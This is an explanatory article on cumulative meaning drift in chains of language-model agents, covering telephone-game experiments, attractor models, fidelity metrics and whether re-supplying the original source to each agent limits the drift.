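# Re-anchoring and fidelity checks against cumulative drift in chains of AI agents

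## What is cumulative drift in a chain of language models, and how is it measured?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Developers often connect several calls to such models in a row. For example, one call extracts the findings of a report, the next turns them into a briefing, and another shortens the briefing to an email. This sequence is a pipeline, or chain, and each model call with its own role is an agent. A *hop* is one step in the chain, in which an agent receives a text, processes it and passes the result on. The *source* is the original document, claim or instruction that entered the chain.

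*Cumulative drift* is the growing difference in meaning between the source and the current text as the chain gets longer. If an agent receives only its predecessor's text, it can't recover a qualifier dropped two hops earlier or tell an invented detail from a reported one. *Fidelity* is the extent to which an output keeps the content of the source, adding nothing and dropping nothing that matters. Fidelity is hard to judge, largely because any summary has to drop something, and what matters depends on who will use it.

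Psychologists have studied the same process in people since Frederic Bartlett's work of 1932. In a design known as a transmission chain, one person receives a story and retells it to the next, who retells it in turn, as in the game of telephone. Later theory, as summarised in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), predicts that when each learner receives only the previous learner's output, what survives drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expect. Experiments on language models adopted this design, with models in place of people.

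### From a product report to an advertisement in three hops

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a chain of three agents that turns a technical report into an advertisement. A user supplies the report, which contains a product's parameters and test results. An agent acting as an R&D engineer reads it and writes an interpretation. A second agent, acting as an advertising designer, drafts promotional copy from that interpretation without seeing the report. A third, acting as a product manager, receives only the draft and polishes it into the final advertisement. Each agent is given only the aim of its role, with no instruction to stay close to the report.

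OpenAI's GPT-5, which took no part in the writing, then compared the advertisement with the report and gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means full factual agreement. Scores of 2 to 3 mean mild exaggeration, such as calling a fast chip extremely fast. Scores of 4 to 6 mean the advertisement omits important constraints, such as calling a device "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. Scores of 7 to 8 mean severe inaccuracies, such as presenting battery life from a laboratory test as a promise for all conditions. Scores of 9 to 10 mean the advertisement makes claims with no basis in the report.

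The researchers ran five products through the chain, three times each. The mean scores were 5.67 for one product, 6.33 for three and 7.33 for the other, so most lay at the upper edge of the band for missing constraints. The researchers also classified 61 individual deviations. Of these, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, 3 were misrepresentations and only 2 were fabrications, the failure people most readily associate with language models.

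The experiment cannot separate the effect of the handoffs from the effect of the advertising genre, because its five groups differed only in the product report. Advertisements routinely exaggerate and leave out limits, so a single agent with the full report might also have scored a 5 or a 6. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the drift arises because agents late in the chain cannot check against the source. They scored only the final text, so the results show how far it had drifted after three hops but not how the drift grew. The scale also reflects the kind of error more than the amount. Under the rubric, an advertisement with one invented claim should score 9 or 10, while one that drops several safety limits may score no higher than 6.

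### How the distance grows over many rounds

Tracking how drift grows requires a longer chain and a measurement at every step. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They drew 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (books, film scripts and BBC news from 2024) and used six intermediate languages: French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. The main experiments used two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion parameters) and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B (about 7 billion). The more complex chains also used a 9-billion-parameter model from Google.

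One example starts from a news sentence about a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. With Llama and Thai, the second round still has the driver, the slab and the car. By the tenth round, a bus is fined $50,000 after a large rock comes loose from it. By the fiftieth, the bus has gone from offender to victim and receives $50,000 in compensation because the rock hit it. By the hundredth, a small car receives the compensation. The figure of 50,000 survived all hundred rounds, but it changed from the value of a car in pounds to a fine and then a payout in dollars. Checking only that the numbers in the final text also occur in the source would not have flagged it.

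The researchers measured factual decline with FActScore, a method that splits a text into small separate claims and has a judge model, here Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each one against a reference, in this case the original document. On the news articles, the average change in score per round was −0.004 for Llama with French and −0.018 with Thai. For Mistral it was −0.007 and −0.038. These averages are useful for ranking the conditions, but multiplying them by a hundred does not give the total loss. The score is the share of claims that are supported, so it can fall by at most 1, and a loss of 0.038 cannot have recurred in every round. The uncertainty is also large, with a standard error of 0.022 on the −0.038 figure.

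Mohamed and colleagues had expected more damage from languages unlike English, and the ranking broadly supports this. They contrast languages in Latin script with the others, but script cannot fully explain the ranking, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters and still did slightly worse than Chinese with Mistral on the news articles (−0.027 against −0.024). Their summary also names how common a language is in a model's training data, which fits the results better. If that is the reason, the speed of drift depends on how well a model performs each step, and better models should drift more slowly on the same task. A stricter prompt and a lower temperature, which makes word choice less random, slowed the decline in these small models. The figures come from models from 2023 and 2024 and cannot replace measurements on the frontier models of 2026.

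Rewriting within one language has its own form of drift. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures how expressions of certainty change when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. In medical texts, a Claude 4.5 model distorted certainty in 20% of cases after one rewrite and in 40% after five. Shifts towards less certainty stayed roughly flat over the same rounds, below 15% for four of the five models tested. Random noise would push statements both ways, so the imbalance suggests a bias that recurs with each rewrite. The distortion was also larger when the models always took the most probable next word, with no random sampling, which supports this explanation.

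Drift does not always continue indefinitely. The abstract of *LLM as a Broken Telephone* calls degradation inevitable, which is too strong as a general statement. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports chains of repeated rephrasing in which some texts kept drifting while others fell into short cycles of the same few versions. Round trips through French with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, often settled early and at most alternated between nearly identical variants. The near-zero decline for French in the hundred-round experiment is compatible with that result.

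A chain's text can stop changing while still being far from the source. *Markovian Generation Chains* plots each text against the one directly before it, and that curve flattens once the text stops changing, however far it is from the source. Only a comparison with the source measures drift. A developer who compares neighbouring texts will see small differences at every hop and may wrongly conclude that the total is small too.

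### Attractors: where chains tend to end up

An *attractor* is a kind of text that a chain tends towards from many different starting texts. The idea comes from research on cultural evolution, where it explains why stories or customs that began very differently end up in similar forms.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) quantified cumulative drift in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They sent 20 human-written texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments) through chains of 50 model calls, or generations. Each chain used one of three tasks throughout: rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, or continuing it. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and ran each text five times per model and task, which produced 100 chains for each pairing. At every generation, they used software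 to measure toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity of tone, reading difficulty and length.

For each property the researchers then drew a straight line through the 100 chains, predicting the final value from the initial one:

p(50) = I + s · p(0)

Here p(0) is the value in the human text, p(50) the value after 50 generations, I the intercept of the line and s its slope. Now suppose that the output of one such chain enters a second chain of the same kind, then a third, and so on. Applying the line k times gives

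p(50k) = sᵏ · (p(0) − L) + L, with L = I / (1 − s)

If s lies between −1 and 1, sᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows, and the value approaches L whatever the starting text was. L is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. The strength ranges from 0, when the slope s is 1 and differences between starting texts remain in full, to 1, when the slope is 0 and the final value no longer depends on the starting text.

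In an example with invented numbers, positivity runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.48 and s is 0.2. The attractor's position is then 0.48 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.6 and its strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An angry text that starts at −0.7 reaches 0.48 + 0.2 × (−0.7) = 0.34 after 50 generations and about 0.55 after 100. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.66 and then about 0.61. Each block of 50 generations multiplies the gap between the two texts by s, so it shrinks from 1.6 to 0.32 and then to 0.064. In the first block, the angry text moves by more than a full point and the cheerful one by about a quarter of a point, because the angry text starts farther from the same attractor.

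In the real data, every combination of model, task and property had a slope that leads to such a fixed point. Less constrained tasks had stronger attractors. Continuing a text had the strongest, followed by taking inspiration from it and then rephrasing it. With 95% probability, the difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was between 0.22 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity had the strongest attractor of the four properties and converged quickly on a narrow peak near zero. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, the smaller Llama and Mixtral (another Mistral AI model). The results held with 100 starting texts instead of 20 and with reworded prompts, but the researchers ran both checks on a single small model.

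One of the starting texts was an angry comment telling another user that he is no friend, that he made a false accusation and that he sneered at the commenter's service in Vietnam. After fifty generations with GPT-3.5, the continuation chain ended in a tender farewell to a dead friend, and the inspiration chain ended in an essay on authentic relationships. The rephrasing chain, in which the model was explicitly instructed to preserve the meaning, stayed on the subject. But its final version politely announces the end of a friendship, although the commenter had denied that there was one.

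Perez and colleagues conclude that testing one output does not predict what a chain will do. In most conditions, the spread of values late in the chain differed significantly from the spread after a single step. In the inspiration task, for example, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one step, but by the ninth generation Llama3-8B was much less toxic than Mistral-7B.

The strength measure can be misread because a slope near zero shows only that the final value no longer depends on the first. This can happen when all chains end at one value, but also when they scatter without any relation to where they began. For the two Llama models, the final positivity values formed two separate peaks. A straight line has only one fixed point, which for data like these may lie between the peaks, where few texts end up. As a check, the researchers estimated attractors from the first 10 generations,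 compared them with the outputs after 50, and judged by eye that they matched well. The choice of properties is a larger limitation. They cover tone, difficulty and length but not meaning, so a text could keep all four values even if every fact in it were reversed.

### Lost content, added content and convergence

In everyday discussion, "drift" can mean three things: a chain loses content from the source, a chain adds content that was not in the source, or several chains that began with different texts grow more alike, which is called *convergence*. A countermeasure for one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

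Two invented product notes show how a chain can lose content while its unsupported claims decrease. Watch A withstands pool water but not salt water, and its battery lasted 15 hours in the laboratory. Watch B withstands both, and its battery lasted 9 hours in the laboratory. After one hop, both texts still contain all three claims, but each has gained an invented one: scratch-proof glass for A and a five-year warranty for B. Some hops later, cautious agents have cut everything that looked doubtful or secondary, and both texts read, "The watch withstands pool water." Each text has lost two of its three original claims, and the two are now identical, although their sources differed on salt water and battery life. A check for unsupported statements would record steady improvement, because the added claims in each text fell from one to none.

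The reverse is also possible. Two chains may keep every claim from their sources but add different inventions, so that the texts grow further apart. The regression from the attractor study also shows that texts can drift without the distances between them changing. With a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of 0.1, every text becomes more positive by 0.1 in every block of 50 generations, so the distances between them stay the same.

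Convergence also needs a different experiment, because it is a property of a set of chains, while loss and addition can be seen by comparing one chain with its source. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) compares the endpoints of many AI-to-AI chains to see whether information converges, stabilises or disperses. Convergence is not a concern for a company that runs one contract through one pipeline, but it is for an office that condenses ten thousand complaints in separate chains. A common attractor would erase the unusual complaint, and each summary might still look acceptable on its own.

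### Five measures applied to one sentence

Suppose the source sentence is "The watch is waterproof in swimming pools but not in salt water", and the chain returns "The watch is waterproof in swimming pools." The returned sentence is still true, but it omits the limit about salt water.

The measure that takes the fewest resources is the distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. One common comparison treats the two lists as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine. The two watch sentences share their subject, predicate and most of their words, so the distance between them will be small. It would probably also be small for a sentence that allows salt water and forbids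 pools. Embedding distance is useful for finding texts that have left the subject altogether, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the change was a loss or an addition.

Entailment gives the comparison a direction. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Entailment models judge a pair of texts in one direction at a time, so the check runs twice, once from source to output and once from output to source.

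| Output of the chain | Does the source entail the output? | Does the output entail the source? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watch is waterproof in swimming pools but not in salt water. | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The watch is waterproof in swimming pools. | Yes | No | Loss |
| The watch is waterproof in swimming pools but not in salt water, and it weighs 40 grams. | No | Yes | Addition |
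| The watch is waterproof. | No | No | Loss and addition |

The bottom row of the table has the shortest sentence and the strongest claim, because deleting "in swimming pools" makes the claim broader. Removing a hedge, such as "may" in "may cause headaches", also strengthens a claim. Omitting words can therefore add content. The advertising rubric has this ambiguity too, since it counts the "beach-ready" device as a case of missing constraints, although the word implies something that the report did not support. How many of the 32 omissions in that experiment would get past a check for unsupported claims depends on how many of them broadened or strengthened a claim.

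Two-way entailment is too strict for longer texts, because every summary drops something and so cannot entail its source. The usual alternative splits the output into atomic claims, the smallest statements that one can check separately, and computes the share that the source supports. The shortened watch sentence contains one claim, which the source supports, so it scores 1 out of 1, or 100%. This score ignores omissions, so a chain can reach 100% by deleting everything except one supported sentence. Measuring omissions requires a second score, which splits the source into claims (waterproof in pools, not waterproof in salt water) and computes the share that the output still contains, here 1 out of 2.

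In the hundred-round translation experiment, Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore in its usual direction, checking statements in the output against the source, so the factual decline they measured reflects statements that the chain had altered or invented. The score would hardly have changed if a round only deleted a correct sentence, and it would have risen if the round deleted a wrong one. They also reported several measures of word overlap, including one chosen to register missing words, but these cannot be used to distinguish a dropped fact from a changed phrase.

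Question probes test whether a reader can still get information from the source by reading only the final text. Before the chain starts, someone writes questions that the source answers, such as "Can the owner wear the watch in the sea?" Afterwards, a model answers them from the final text alone. Here the source gives the answer "no" and the shortened sentence gives no answer, which reveals the omission. The probes detect only losses that someone thought to ask about. The answering model must also be allowed to reply that the text doesn't answer the question. Otherwise it may guess correctly from general knowledge that salt water damages many watches, which would hide the loss.

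The last measure is the change in what people or agents do with the text, rather than in the text itself. An agent that orders stock for a beach shop should turn the watch down if it reads the source, but may well order a hundred if it reads the shortened sentence. For a hotel with an indoor pool, the same omission changes nothing. This measure comes closest to the harm that drift can cause, so its results do not carry over from one use to another. It can also miss damage when a distorted text happens to lead to the right choice. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* uses this kind of measure, testing how well knowledge of a task passes down a chain by comparing it with the task's known rules. Its controls separate what the chain loses from what a single message loses.

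### When the measures disagree

In practice researchers compute several of these quantities at once, and they may not change together. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Unlike in the chains above, every agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers. There was no source document to preserve, and the researchers checked the claims in each answer against a list of verified facts about the topic.

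The study's main measure is a hallucination score between 0 and 1, which combines each claim's similarity to the verified facts with a judge model's verdict. In the chains of three agents, this score improved by more than a third, falling from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy, the agreement between claims and verified facts, got slightly worse, falling from 0.789 to 0.769.

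Changes to individual claims explain a good part of this. The researchers matched claims between neighbouring agents and classified the transitions. In 35.2% of transitions the later agent corrected a faulty claim, and in 19.4% it weakened one. In another 11.4% it deleted a claim, and in 3.8% it "overcorrected", spoiling or removing something correct. A deleted claim can no longer count as a hallucination. The scoring method adds to the effect because a claim that resembles none of the listed facts scores badly even if it is true. An agent that cuts unusual but correct detail therefore improves the average.

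Which method performs best also depends on the measure. Jamshidi and colleagues compared their chain with a single agent, an agent that reasons step by step, and an agent that retrieves documents before answering. The chain had the lowest hallucination score of the four (0.272) and the single agent had the highest (0.417). But the chain was also the least factually accurate, scoring 0.769, compared with 0.792 for the single agent and 0.815 for the retrieving agent.

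The drop from 0.422 to 0.272 may also be partly due to a difference between two models. In the paper's tables, Llama's average score over all its answers equals the last agent's score in the three-agent chains to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average is exactly the mean of the two first-agent scores. It therefore appears that in these runs GPT-5.3 always opened the chain and Llama always closed the three-agent chains. A separate test with the models in all six possible orders suggests that the difference between models doesn't explain the whole improvement, since chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, below that model's average of 0.418 as opener.

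The same six orders show almost exactly the same disagreement. The two that ended with Llama had the lowest hallucination scores, 0.263 and 0.271, but two of the three lowest accuracies, 0.772 and 0.769. The two that ended with GPT-5.3 had the highest hallucination scores and the highest accuracies, 0.789 and 0.791. A developer would therefore put Llama at the end of the chain if choosing by hallucination score, but GPT-5.3 if choosing by factual accuracy.

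## Does passing the original source to every agent stop the drift?

An agent that receives only its predecessor's text works under a limit that no better model or prompt can remove. Information theory describes this limit in the data-processing inequality. Let S be the source and M(t) the text after t hops. If each agent sees only the text directly before it, then

I(S; M(t+1)) ≤ I(S; M(t))

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which reading one text reduces a reader's uncertainty about another. In words, no text in the chain can carry more information about the source than the text before it. Once the notes on Watch A and Watch B have both been shortened to "The watch withstands pool water", an agent that receives only this sentence can't tell which note it came from, however capable the model is.

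The inequality limits how much information about the source can survive each hop, but it does not require any loss, since an agent that copies its input word for word loses nothing. When each agent sees only its predecessor's text, however, later agents cannot recover what an earlier one lost. Re-anchoring also gives each agent the source, so an agent can restore a qualifier that disappeared five hops earlier.

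### What a lost detail costs the final decision

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies this reasoning to decisions. Let Y be whatever the last agent has to get right, such as the answer to a question, and let V(H) be the lowest expected loss achievable with information H. If an agent turns H into a message M and adds nothing new about Y, then V(M) ≥ V(H). The best decision based on M can be as good as the best decision based on H, but no better. The same holds for any network of agents, however many planners, critics and reviewers it contains, as long as none of them brings in new information.

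For a chain, the researchers also show how the losses add up. They use logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives less probability to the right answer. With M(0) as the original information and L hops,

V(M(L)) − V(M(0)) = I(Y; M(0) | M(1)) + I(Y; M(1) | M(2)) + … + I(Y; M(L−1) | M(L))

Each term is the amount of information about the answer lost at one hop. No term can be negative, so a later hop can't restore information lost at an earlier one.

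In an invented example, half the watches in a catalogue withstand salt water, so a note stating whether a particular watch does carries 1 bit of information on that question. Each hop drops the statement in a quarter of cases, regardless of whether the watch withstands salt water. On average, 0.75 bits remain after the first hop and 0.5625 after the second. The two hops lose 0.25 and 0.1875 bits, which add up to the total loss of 0.4375 bits.

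The paper also shows that if the last agent receives a further signal along with the message, the best possible decision can't get worse, and for some decisions it gets better whenever the signal contains something relevant that the message lacks. The original source, which re-anchoring supplies, is such a signal. An agent that only rereads and criticises its predecessor's draft has no information beyond the message, so it can't improve the best possible decision.

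Ao and colleagues tested chains on 200 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. In the three-agent chain, the first agent read the question and wrote an analysis. The second reasoned through the options using only that analysis, and the third picked an answer using only the second agent's text. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, accuracy fell from 90.7% for a single agent to 41.2% for two agents, 43.5% for three and 22.5% for five.

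These drops are probably much larger than in an ordinary handoff. The prompt told the first agent not to answer the question and did not ask it to copy the options, so the last agent may have had to choose between answers it had never seen. The result also varies with the sample, since the same three-agent design scored 58.1% on a set of 50 questions. The main limitation is that the researchers ran no chain in which every agent saw the question, so the experiment measures the damage from withholding the source but not how much of it re-anchoring would repair.

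### Background knowledge and imperfect readers

A chain can become more accurate without breaking the inequality. Suppose the salt-water limit has disappeared, and a later agent adds it back because salt water damages many watches. The text agrees with the source again, and its fidelity score would rise. But the agent would have added the same limit for a watch that withstands salt water, so the addition is a good guess based on watches in general and recovers no lost information about this one.

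Two further tests by Ao and colleagues indicate when such guesses are good enough. On the MMLU questions, a single agent scored 87.2% with access to Wikipedia and 90.7% without it, although only the prompt without Wikipedia asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then wrote questions about 200 fictional entities, which no model could know from training. Accuracy on these was 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. Passing the source along should therefore matter most for content that a model cannot guess, such as the figures in an internal report or an unusual exception in a contract. A chain is also likely to lose this content if texts drift towards what the agents already expect, as the theory of transmission chains predicts.

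The formal results also assume an ideal reader, who would not need the predecessor's text once the source is available, because that text contains no information about the source that is missing from the source itself. A real model, however, may answer better from a good two-page summary than from the 300 pages behind it, even though the summary contains less information. The theory shows that access to the source makes recovery possible, but experiments are needed to measure how much real models recover.

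### A simple model of partial anchoring

An agent with both texts will usually draw on each of them. The following model, which is only an illustration with invented numbers, shows what this does to drift. Let d(t) be the distance between the attractor and the text after t hops, so that d(0) is the distance at which the source starts. Without the source, each hop removes a share k of the remaining distance. With it, the output is a mixture in which the source has weight w and the predecessor's text has weight 1 − w:

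d(t+1) = (1 − w)(1 − k) · d(t) + w · d(0)

With k = 0.2, the following shares of the original distance remain:

| Weight of the source | After 1 hop | After 3 hops | After 10 hops | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 80% | 51% | 11% | 0% |
| w = 0.2 | 84% | 67% | 56% | 56% |
| w = 0.5 | 90% | 84% | 83% | 83% |

Without anchoring, the text ends up at the attractor. With any positive weight on the source it stops short, at a distance of

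w · d(0) / (w + k(1 − w))

Partial anchoring therefore bounds drift without removing it. In this model, small amounts of anchoring have the largest effect. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 preserves 56% of the distance in the long run, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 preserves another 27 or 28 points. Preserving 95% requires a weight of about 0.79. The gap between two chains with the same attractor follows the same formula, so anchoring also limits convergence.

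The model overstates the benefit of anchoring because it assumes that agents don't distort what they take from the source. In practice, an agent also rewrites the source material in its own way. If the pull applies to the whole mixture, the long-run shares fall to 44% for w = 0.2 and 67% for w = 0.5. Even an agent that works only from the source keeps 80%, the same share that survives a single hop.

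A developer can decide what to put into the prompt but cannot set w directly. The weight depends on what the agent does with the source, and that in turn depends partly on the form in which it arrives. There are four common ways to supply it:

| Method | What the agent receives | Which losses can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | The whole document at every hop | Details that the model overlooks in a long text |
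| Retrieved passages | Parts of the source that a search or extraction step selects | Details in the parts that this step leaves out |
| Pointer to a stored file | An address and a tool for opening the file | Details that the agent does not think to look up |
| Periodic reminder | A short restatement at certain hops | Details missing from the reminder, and anything lost after the last one |

### Source passages alongside the summaries

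*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) compares several of these options on documents of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It starts from a common method for texts that exceed a model's input limit, which cuts the document into chunks of 8,000 tokens, summarises each chunk, and repeatedly merges neighbouring summaries until one is left. Each merge is a hop, and in the standard version its only input is the summaries from the level below.

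The researchers added passages from the source to these merges. They selected the passages in three ways: with a program trained to pick out important sentences, with a keyword search that used the summary as its query, and by having the summarising model cite the passages it had used. They tested each method both with the passages alongside the summaries and with the passages in place of the summaries. They used two sizes of Llama 3.1, from 2024, on 151 collections of US court documents and 194 books.

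The table gives the larger model's results for the books. PRISMA measures how many atomic claims the generated summary shares with an expert's summary. SummaC and AlignScore compare the generated summary with the book. Higher is better for all three.

| What the model works from | PRISMA (against the expert's summary) | SummaC (against the book) | AlignScore (against the book) |
|---|---|---|---|
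| The whole book in one step | 35.2 | 38.4 | 57.9 |
| Summaries only | 42.2 | 39.1 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and extracted passages | 45.6 | 37.6 | 58.5 |
| Extracted passages only | 23.5 | 41.6 | 59.7 |

Adding passages raised agreement with the expert's summary by 3.4 points for the books and by 1.5 points (from 48.2 to 49.7) for the court documents. Scores measured against the book itself hardly changed, and one fell. These results are clearer evidence that the passages helped the model choose what to include than that they reduced its unsupported statements.

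Replacing the summaries had the opposite effect. Agreement with the book rose, and AlignScore reached 78.4 when the replacements were passages that the model had cited. But agreement with the expert's summary fell by almost half. Ou and Lapata found that the resulting summaries focused on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, because a passage describes one event in the space a summary could use to cover several.

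To check the automatic scores, the researchers compared the claims in the summaries of one novel with its text. They judged 72.7% of the claims correct when the model had both summaries and passages, 59.1% with summaries only and 48.8% with passages only. This supports using both, but the sample is tiny. The first two percentages fit summaries of 22 claims each, which would make the difference between them only three claims.

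The design also leaves much of the original limit in place. Only the first level selects passages from the document. Each later level selects from the passages kept by the level below, so a passage dropped at one level can't return. The search also uses the summary as its query. If the summary no longer mentions salt water, the search is unlikely to find the page that does, and if the summary contains an error, the search favours passages that resemble the error. Searching the complete source at every merge, with queries from the original task as well as the current text, would avoid both problems, but Ou and Lapata did not test this.

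### A file that agents can open

With a pointer, the source stays in storage and an agent opens it only when necessary, which saves tokens at the other hops. The source's wording also stays intact because no agent has to repeat it. Agents can also attach the address to each claim as part of a provenance record. The risk is that an agent may not open the source if the text it receives is fluent and looks complete.

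The fictional-entity test in the study by Ao and colleagues gives an idea of how well optional lookup can work. The agent reached 82.7%, far above chance, although the answer was available for every question. The paper does not separate errors where the agent skipped the lookup from errors where it used the tool and still answered wrongly. The test also made the need for a lookup unusually obvious, because the agent had a question about an unknown name and no draft that seemed to answer it.

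Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that uses storage in a similar way. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to external memory, because the system cuts off the agent's context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, which search for information in parallel and return their findings. When the research is complete, a separate citation agent receives the report and the documents and looks for the passages that support each claim.

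At the end, then, an agent goes back to the documents only to find support for the report's statements. It can discover that a statement has no support, but it doesn't look for findings that a subagent left out, so this step mainly protects against additions. Anthropic reports that the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, but gives no separate figures for the memory or the citation step, and no measure of drift.

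The account does report that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents about fifteen times as many. Most of those tokens go to searching and parallel work, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many tokens re-anchoring takes. They do explain why developers hesitate to send every document to every agent. In Anthropic's design, each subagent has its own context and passes on only a condensed result. In mid-2025, the company considered such systems a poor fit for tasks in which all agents must share the same context, and full re-anchoring turns a task into one of this kind.

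### Periodic reminders

A reminder restates the goal or the key points at chosen steps. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested reminders in *Drift No More?*, using conversations in which one language model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and another plays the service agent. Two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2-7B played the customer. At every turn, the researchers compared the customer model's word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They compared conversations without reminders to conversations in which the customer's goal was restated at turns 4 and 7.

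| Model playing the customer | KL divergence without reminders | KL divergence with reminders | Judge's score without reminders | Judge's score with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The divergence fell by 6% to 12% on average over all turns. That average includes turns before the first reminder, so the effect on later turns may have been larger. A judge model, OpenAI's o1, rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character on a scale from 1 to 5, and its scores rose by 16% to 27%. A third measure, similarity of meaning to the reference replies, barely changed, falling slightly for two of the three models. Another table in the paper shows the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B falling from 0.42 to 0.29, a much larger reduction on a quite different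 scale, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift settles at an equilibrium, which reminders then lower. They fitted a line that predicts the change in divergence from one turn to the next from its current value, and they interpret a negative slope as a force pulling the conversation back. But a slope near −1 also appears when values fluctuate at random around a fixed average, because an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. Three of their six slopes are within about 0.05 of −1. Another, for the smaller Llama with reminders, is −2.44, which taken literally would mean that deviations from the equilibrium grow by 44% at every turn. Reminders also don't lower every estimated equilibrium, since the one for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7. The data do support the claim that divergence did not build up over these short conversations.

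Only part of this applies to pipelines. In the conversations, the model always had the goal and the full history in its context, so a reminder repeated information it already had. In a chain without access to the source, a reminder would supply missing information and could have a larger effect. But a customer's goal fits into a few sentences, while a reminder of a long report is itself a summary that has to leave most of the report out. The conversation results also measure agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with a source.

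The timing of reminders also matters in a chain. In the illustrative model with k = 0.2, suppose that every fifth hop gives the source a weight of 0.5 and the other hops do not see it. In the long run, the text retains about 60% of the original distance just after a reminder and about 25% just before the next. A pipeline that ends shortly before a reminder is due therefore outputs text near its most drifted, so the last hop is a sensible place for a reminder.

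### When an agent has the source but does not use it

The main objection to re-anchoring is that models use long inputs unevenly, so a source in the prompt has little influence, especially if a shorter and more recent text from another agent covers the same material. In the anchoring model, w may then be close to zero even though every agent receives the full source.

The clearest evidence comes from chains that work with images. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) studied agents that discuss questions about a picture. Every agent has the original picture and the earlier agents' text. The researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the model's calculations. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, average attention to the picture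 fell from 0.165 at the first turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth, 62% below the first. Attention to the instructions, which include the earlier agents' descriptions, rose.

Part of this drop may be mechanical. The text grows with every turn, so the picture's share of attention would shrink even if the model treated every part of the input alike. But the answers also got worse, even though the source was available at every step. Performance began to decline at around five turns, and after twenty it was below that of a single agent.

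As a remedy, Yu and colleagues pass on selected pieces of the picture together with the text. They select the pieces that receive a marked peak of attention in the model's middle layers. Removing a quarter of such pieces from those layers cut accuracy on an object recognition test from 85.2% to 52.9%, while removing a random quarter cut it only to 78.9%. A small extra network adapts the selected pieces to the question, and the next agent receives them alongside the full picture. The method also shifts the middle layers' attention towards the picture.

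Across six models and four ways of connecting the agents, average benchmark scores improved by 2.4% to 3.8%. The researchers also devised a score, judged by GPT-5, for how severe false statements are and how far they spread. It fell by 34% to 40%. The method added 8% to 13% to the running time of a model with 7 billion parameters, about 5% for one with 13 billion and under 4% for one with 34 billion. It requires additional training, which could account for some of the gain, but it brought only a marginal improvement with a single agent, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the relay. Five existing techniques for reducing false statements in single models lowered average benchmark scores in these chains by 0.5% to 2.6%.

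Developers who use a commercial model through its public interface can't use this method, because they can't adjust the model's attention or insert pieces of its internal representation. They can apply the same principle in text by placing the few source passages that matter next to the claims they concern. The combined arrangement in Ou and Lapata's study did roughly this and performed best in the manual check.

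In that study, Llama 3.1 also did worse on the expert comparison when it read the whole book in one step (35.2) than when it merged summaries that had already lost most of the text (42.2). The researchers cut off any text beyond the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. This matters for the court documents, which averaged 156,000 tokens, but it probably explains less of the gap for the books, which averaged 133,000. The reminder experiment fits the same pattern, because repeating a goal already in the context still changed the models' behaviour.

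These results show that supplying the source is not enough to stop the drift, though it may still help. None of the three studies varied the length of a written source, or the position of a fact within it, while agents passed a text along a chain. The studies also used mostly small or 2024 language models, and the effect may be weaker in the frontier models of 2026.

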